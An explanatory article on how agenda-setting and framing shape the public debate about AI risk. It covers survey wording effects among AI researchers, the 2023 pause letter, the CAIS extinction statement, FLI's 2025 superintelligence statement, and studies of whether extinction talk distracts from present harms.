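# Framing and agenda-setting in the public debate about AI risk and whether safety can be achieved

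## What agenda-setting and framing mean, and what is disputed about AI safety

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The term also refers to the public debate about what companies and governments should do about that harm. The harms discussed range from biased hiring software and fake videos to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control.

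Outsiders find the AI safety debate hard to follow. Jaipragas (2026), in *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, complained of a "torrent of specialist jargon" and a growing list of feared disasters. For the US broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, described a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Part of the difficulty is that participants are often answering different questions, such as whether anyone can make very capable AI safe in time, how fast companies should go, or who gets to decide. The choice of question affects what people pay attention to and can settle some points before the argument starts. Media scholars and psychologists have studied this kind of influence for more than fifty years, mostly under the names agenda-setting and framing.

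### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people and governments pay attention to, rather than what they think about them. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

Two journalism professors at the University of North Carolina, McCombs and Shaw, tested the idea of agenda-setting during the 1968 US presidential election. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they studied 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill who were still uncommitted, since such people seemed most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also coded the political coverage in nine outlets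 that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They then compared how much emphasis the media gave each main issue with how often voters named it. The correlation was +.967 for prominent stories and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

Correlations that high warrant some suspicion because the paper's tables list only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a near-perfect correlation is much easier to get with five points than with fifty. McCombs and Shaw also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so the result can't show whether a person who read more about law and order worried more about it.

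McCombs and Shaw conceded that a correlation does not prove influence. Voters and journalists might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been following their audience. They thought both unlikely, because few voters see a presidential campaign except through the media, and none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill. They also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate echoed the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their side. Most later comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's have found correlations of +.50 or more, which are less striking than the original result but probably more believable.

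In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to identify and classify the AI harms described in 31,252 articles, which outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up most often, both overall and in left-leaning US outlets, while right-leaning US outlets wrote most about malicious actors misusing AI. Two American readers could therefore form different ideas of which AI problem is urgent, even if neither had read anything false. Counting articles cannot show whether readers adopt their outlet's priorities.

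### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects, causes or remedies stand out and others recede. It overlaps with agenda-setting. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) explains that researchers who began by counting issues went on to study which attributes of an issue the media stress, which is close to framing.

The most commonly used definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), who wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a certain view of the problem. A frame can define the problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. Suppose a chatbot helps a teenager write malicious software. One reporter might present this as a faulty product made by a careless company, with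 stricter liability as the remedy. Another might present it as an early sign of machines that nobody can control, in which case the remedy looks more like slowing AI development. Both could do this without inventing any facts. Entman stresses that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader, which people who analyse rhetoric tend to forget.

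Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, someone describes the same facts in different words, so any change in the answers must come from the wording. The standard example is Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which asked students to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain outcome, A. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes, now labelled C and D and described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. Under C, 400 people would die, while D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose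 C, and 78% chose D.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life counts for slightly less than the last. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Likewise, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so they prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths.

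Emphasis framing means stressing different considerations about one issue. In survey research on AIDS that Entman uses as an example, a majority of the American public supported the rights of people with the disease when the question emphasized civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

The distinction affects how harshly to judge people who change their answers. Choosing A in one wording and D in the other is inconsistent, but a person who warms to mandatory testing after hearing about public health may have heard a reason to support it. Most framing in the debate about AI is of this second kind. Job losses, extinction and competition with China are different considerations, and someone can change which policy they prefer after hearing about them without having been tricked.

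### How wording changed the answers of AI researchers

Experts are also susceptible to these effects. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part in its survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers, and a peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. For several topics, the team wrote more than one version of a question and randomly assigned respondents to a version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large gap between their answers suggests that the difference between the versions caused it.

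One survey question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another version asked the same about occupations. Both told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years. The two dates should be closer together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Earlier waves of the survey, in 2016 and 2022, also had gaps of more than 60 years.

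The wording may not explain the whole difference between the two groups' answers. Before the general question, respondents in the occupations group had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents pictured machines replacing workers, despite being told to consider only whether this was feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, makes the same mistake when it describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

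A cleaner test varied the answer format. Half the respondents were given fixed years and estimated the probability, for example the chance that machines can do every task within 20 years. The other half were given fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years. Both formats describe the same curve, so this comes close to equivalence framing. The 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and gave the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 is therefore partly a result of combining them. Fixed probabilities alone would have put it around 2040, and fixed years alone around 2057.

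On extinction, each respondent saw one of three wordings.

| What AI researchers had to put a probability on (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
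| The first wording, with a limit of 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers in the middle row are higher than those in the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The same happened in 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%. Perhaps people find a specific route to disaster easier to picture than disaster in general. Another question asked respondents to divide 100 percentage points among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the last. In that format, the mean for the worst outcome dropped to 9%, though the median was again 5%. Overall, wording changed the dates far more than it changed the typical estimate of extinction risk.

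Karger and colleagues (2023), cited by Grace and colleagues, found a much larger effect on risk estimates. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, its leader Katja Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Both points are fair, but neither shows which format gets closer to people's real beliefs.

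Comparisons without random assignment are much harder to interpret. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first extinction question, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, the adapted question included an extra condition, the answers were given in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to the gap. Polls of the general public have the same problem whenever pollsters word their questions differently.

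According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Editors could just as accurately have led with the finding that 86% of respondents thought AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

As forecasts, all these numbers are out of date. The 2047 estimate was already 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 wave. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon". The 2026 review of forecasts still treated the 2023 wave as the latest large survey of experts. Newer estimates come from a regular panel of experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, and its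 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports one from May and June.

### Presupposition and burden of proof

A question's presuppositions are the assumptions a person accepts by answering it. "How should companies build superintelligence safely?" presupposes that companies will build AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks, and that there is a safe way to do it.

Entman gives a good example from before the Gulf War of 1991. American politicians and journalists really disagreed over whether to attack Iraq at once or to impose sanctions first, with war likely later, but neither option included negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not regard supporters of negotiation as newsworthy, so the idea won few adherents and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. In the debate about AI, the difference between asking whether to build it and asking how to build it comes up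 most directly in arguments over the essays that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in September and November 2026.

A presupposition can be harmless if the questioner states it openly. For one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, so sceptics could answer without conceding that it would.

The side with the burden of proof must make its case before the other side has to act or stop. A regulator carries the burden if a company may release an AI model unless the regulator shows that it is dangerous. The company carries it if it must show that the model is safe before release. Whoever carries the burden usually loses when the evidence is poor, and evidence about future AI is so poor that experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Two people who both put the risk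 of extinction at 5% can still want opposite policies, because one wants proof of danger and the other wants proof of safety.

### Five questions that compete for attention

Most contributions to the debate put one of these questions first:

1. Can anyone make advanced AI safe in time? Researchers who fear a loss of control tend to press this. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes one of them, Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".
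2. How should developers build it safely? This is the favourite of the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, and of many engineers who work on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.
3. How fast should development go? Campaigners for a pause, a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI, press it from one side, and people who fear falling behind China press it from the other.
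4. Who should decide? Legislators and scholars of government ask this most. When the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts, one of their top worries was regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates.
5. Which harms should come first? Researchers on AI ethics, such as the former Google scientist Timnit Gebru, and civil rights groups usually ask this, with discrimination, surveillance and working conditions in mind.

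Many people raise more than one of these questions, and the answers depend on each other. Someone who answers "no" to the first has little reason to ask the second, and will probably favor a very low speed in answer to the third.

Which question comes first also affects whether experts look united. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but they were split on the pace of progress. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, about 38% said faster, and the rest preferred the current speed. Opinion may have changed since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the two surveys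 asked different questions, so their results don't measure how far opinion has moved.

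## Three public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two American nonprofits published three short texts about AI risk and collected signatures for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote a letter calling for a six-month pause and later a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Between the two, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed all three. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticized the pause letter but signed the extinction statement two months later, a difference that the wording of the two texts helps explain.

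### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

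The letter put the burden of proof on developers. It said powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects ...", and that safety protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In criminal trials, the prosecution has to meet that standard. Here the developer would have to meet it, which is very demanding. As precedent, FLI cited the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much lower standard, which most cars meet even though few people would call driving safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

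FLI had in effect required both a pause of at least six months and confidence before resuming, and confidence could take far longer or never come. FLI's letter did not specify what to do if six months passed without that confidence.

Near the top of its open letter, FLI asked about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace humans and loss of control of civilization. It said that decisions about these risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Further down, it called for liability rules, watermarks for synthetic media, tracking of large computing resources and public money for safety research. The first footnote cited both a paper by Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of language models and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. People with different worries could therefore find a reason to sign, although the main demand applied to the few companies able to train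 the most powerful models.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted".

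This was a course paper with a small sample of people who chose to reply, so the proportions may not hold for everyone who signed. Still, it is good evidence that the number of signatures does not show how many people agree with the text. That number is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, while the letter's own page now shows 31,810. FLI has said that people maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early, which may or may not explain the gap.

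Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the proposal. BCS, the British professional body for computing, called a pause unrealistic and said it would give bad actors an advantage.

FLI answered many of the objections in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published nine days after the letter's date. Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI replied that the total computation used in training was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This answer is workable, but the letter contained no threshold. FLI also responded to the worry that other countries would catch up, saying that six months was too short for that. But it conceded in the same document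 that the safety and governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause too short for other countries to catch up is probably also too short to make AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. FLI argued more convincingly that the proposal could help "channel the political will" for those measures, which is closer to what the signatories told Struckman and Kupiec.

Another objection was that some signatories kept building AI. Fortune noted that by July 2023 Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had launched his own AI company, xAI. FLI had suggested that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. That is a fair defense of a company that doesn't want to stop alone, but a weaker one for someone who starts a new company.

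### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a pause or a law, or explain how AI would cause extinction.

Hendrycks deliberately left remedies out of the statement. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite people who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the right response. Each extra demand gives someone a reason not to sign, and this statement contained very little to object to. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The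 Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* notes that the chief executives of Google and Microsoft did not sign. No leader of Meta signed either.

Besides its length, the wording of the CAIS sentence probably made it easier for the company heads to sign. The pause letter blamed AI labs "locked in an out-of-control race", while the CAIS sentence refers to extinction "from AI" without mentioning who makes it. Its first word, "mitigating", presupposes that the risk exists and that people can reduce it. The sentence does not address whether anyone can make advanced AI safe or should build it at all. In Entman's terms, it defines a problem and makes a moral judgement about its importance, but names no cause and suggests no remedy.

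The statement also does not change who bears the burden of proof. A chief executive could sign it and approve a larger training run the same day without contradicting it.

Vice reported that AI researchers and ethicists complained that the statement drew attention away from real problems that some of the signatories had created and not fixed. Other critics suspected the companies of advertising how powerful their products were. Hendrycks told O'Brien that society could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" and start addressing future catastrophes as well. He likened the signatories to nuclear scientists who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, which is a good explanation of why they signed but not of why they kept building AI.

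In the preamble to its statement, CAIS wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may stay quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of respected signatories reduces that fear. If this was the aim, the list of signatories mattered more than the sentence they signed, and fewer people would have signed if the statement had proposed a remedy.

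CAIS has since endorsed stronger demands. In 2026, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular online video creators, invited the public to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Pandemics and nuclear war both cross borders and could kill enormous numbers of people, and most people expect governments to prepare for them in advance. Grouping AI with them treats it as a matter for heads of state and international agencies. This fits well with a proposal Altman and two colleagues had made a week before the CAIS statement, for an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

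The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suits some other ideas less well. Governments manage those risks without expecting to eliminate them. If CAIS had compared AI with new medicines instead, the sentence would have been less frightening, but readers would have thought of an industry whose companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it.

FLI's letter instead listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of technologies that society had paused. The FAQ added the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after halting some of them. All of these are activities that people can decide to stop. FLI's comparisons therefore lend support to stopping work on AI, while CAIS's lend support to managing a danger that is already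 here.

The CAIS sentence ranks priorities and does not say that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% could think that high enough to deserve the same attention. This distinction was lost almost immediately, partly because of CAIS itself. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and The Spokesman-Review's headline had it "on par with nukes". Both headlines compared the size of the risks, which the signatories had not done.

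In the press release, Hendrycks supported the comparison by arguing that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war. The COVID-19 example supports preparing early. The nuclear example is weaker, because the main arms control treaties came long after the first bombs fell, and several countries still keep large arsenals.

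### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Ordinary AI products and research could continue. The statement omits the six-month period and the reference to a particular model that were in FLI's first text.

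News reports usually shortened the conditions to the word "until". FLI wrote, slightly differently, that the prohibition is "not lifted before" they are met. "Until" suggests that safety will be achieved and that development will then resume, while FLI's wording implies neither. In both versions, development may resume only if safety turns out to be achievable, and if it never does, the prohibition is permanent.

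The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and it is heavier than in 2023. Scientists have to agree that it will be safe, and even then the public can refuse. FLI did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or who would enforce the prohibition.

FLI itself used "until" in its press release, which its website now dates to March 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the statement's preamble uses "essentially all". A prohibition based on the looser definition would apply earlier. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed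 safely", though its next paragraph correctly described a prohibition on development. A company could obey a ban on deployment and still build superintelligence in its own laboratory.

Signatories also described the proposal differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions are defensible because the requirement would in effect ban superintelligence until someone could meet it.

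This ambiguity probably helped recruitment, because people who think superintelligence can never be safe could sign for a permanent prohibition, while those who expect a solution in ten years could sign for a delay. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a papal adviser on AI. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The three company heads who had signed the CAIS sentence were not among the names FLI highlighted. By July 2026 the statement's site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's main website showed 134,015.

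The sharpest criticism came from the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose exchange with several signatories appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought the statement was easy to sign only because it was vague, and that any real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". He feared that enforcing a worldwide prohibition would require a global body with too much power. He also objected to the statement's condition, which he paraphrased as "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist.

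Ball had found a real difficulty. If scientists can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building something close to it, a prohibition could block the research needed to lift it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised by Ball's objection because he had assumed the drafters added the condition as a compromise for people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptable level of risk. FLI's text requires a consensus among scientists, not proof, but it doesn't explain how they could reach one.

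Tegmark answered the objection about vagueness by saying that people had been right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended stating a shared goal first and working out plans later. Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement. Tegmark's analogy shows that a demand can be reasonable before anyone has written the law, but not that every such demand can become a workable law, which was Ball's main concern.

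### What followed

Attention to AI risk grew in 2023, but it was already growing before the first letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The share with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The pause letter was public for only the last third of the second period, which ended at about the time CAIS published its one-sentence statement. ChatGPT and the many stories about it are therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the rise as the two statements. The measure also counts words such as "risk" and "harm" even where the danger does not come from AI.

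*Setting the AI Agenda (2024)* found that the number of articles about AI in Sweden rose sharply from January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms (2025)* compared news from six regions and found the most emphasis on existential threats in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. Societal risks appeared in 52.2% of the European articles.

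The phrase "existential risk" had also been spreading for years. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that used it together with AI, with a clear rise from around 2017. She judged that it had become a major talking point by the end of May 2023. Crediting the open letters with that would require counts from the weeks around each publication, and even those would be hard to interpret, partly because Hinton left Google to warn about AI at the start of May, between the two texts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes a similar point about later warnings, some of which reached far more people than others with much the same content.

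The evidence for a link to official action is also mostly about timing. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met President Biden in May 2023, and Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Both events followed the pause letter, but the CAIS sentence was published two weeks after the testimony and so cannot have caused it. By early June the British press was reporting on a planned summit about AI risk. FLI claimed that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. That would be a direct effect, though the account is FLI's own.

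Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did lasting damage. He declined to sign it but was glad at first that it existed. By 2025 he believed that it had weakened the CAIS sentence and let opponents mock anyone worried about advanced AI by implying that they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He offers this as an observer's judgement, without measurements to support it.

The labs did not adopt the pause. At the end of May 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted there was still no moratorium. Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, suspected companies had slowed a little but admitted it was impossible to know. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of frontier companies were still asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

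## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to the harms AI does now. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed such harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Critics made the claim within days of the pause letter and still make it. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. The same month, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) repeated the claim in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already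 Here* (2026) described damage already under way in war and health care.

### What the critics claim

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. The letter had cited their 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, a critique of language models. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter should have addressed three harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their complaint that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" goes too far, since it raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs and called for liability rules.

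Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because they thought it shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". This objection is more about framing than about the amount of attention, since a reader could worry about AI as much as ever and still blame the wrong party.

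The editors of the journal Nature made this criticism too in June 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They suggested that the fear of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also worried that doomsday stories spur countries to race each other and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

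*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, is probably the strongest statement of the hypothesis. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other. They think this breaks down under longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. Reducing its probability by one in a million would then be worth a million lives on average, and no campaign against biased mortgage software could match that. A funder who accepts this arithmetic will always choose work on preventing extinction, which is why Loi and colleagues describe the longtermist framework as "designed to override the other".

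They add that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking what kinds of AI systems society wants and instead ask how to align superintelligence "given that it is coming". That question presupposes that superintelligence will arrive.

The arithmetic does describe how a strict longtermist would spend money. It has less force against people who fear that AI could kill everyone within a few decades, because their concern doesn't depend on counting a trillion future people.

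Talk of extinction might make individuals worry less about present harms, push those harms out of the news, or draw away money and legislators' time. Critics' claims about these effects each need different evidence, because any of the effects could happen without the others. For example, voters could stay just as worried about facial recognition while the committee that might have restricted it spends a year on superintelligence.

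### Individuals' concern

The effect on individuals is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

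In each study, one group read five headlines and opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" measured how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and seriousness, so they added two more questions. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about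 extinction should give immediate risks lower ratings.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
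| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values allow for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, as one would expect. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks went up, though only one of those increases is significant.

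The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just misses significance. This is the largest effect in the table, and a critic would predict it, because a biased algorithm may seem trivial next to the end of humanity. Study 3 did not reproduce it, although participants there rated all the statements, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Study 3 was fairly precise. Based on its p-values, reading about extinction is unlikely to have lowered average ratings of immediate risks by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales.

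In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for all of humanity. Perhaps people who don't believe in a catastrophe also don't think hard about how large it would be, or perhaps a ten-point scale can't show the difference between very large harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. That fits the ratings of capability and likelihood but not those of impact.

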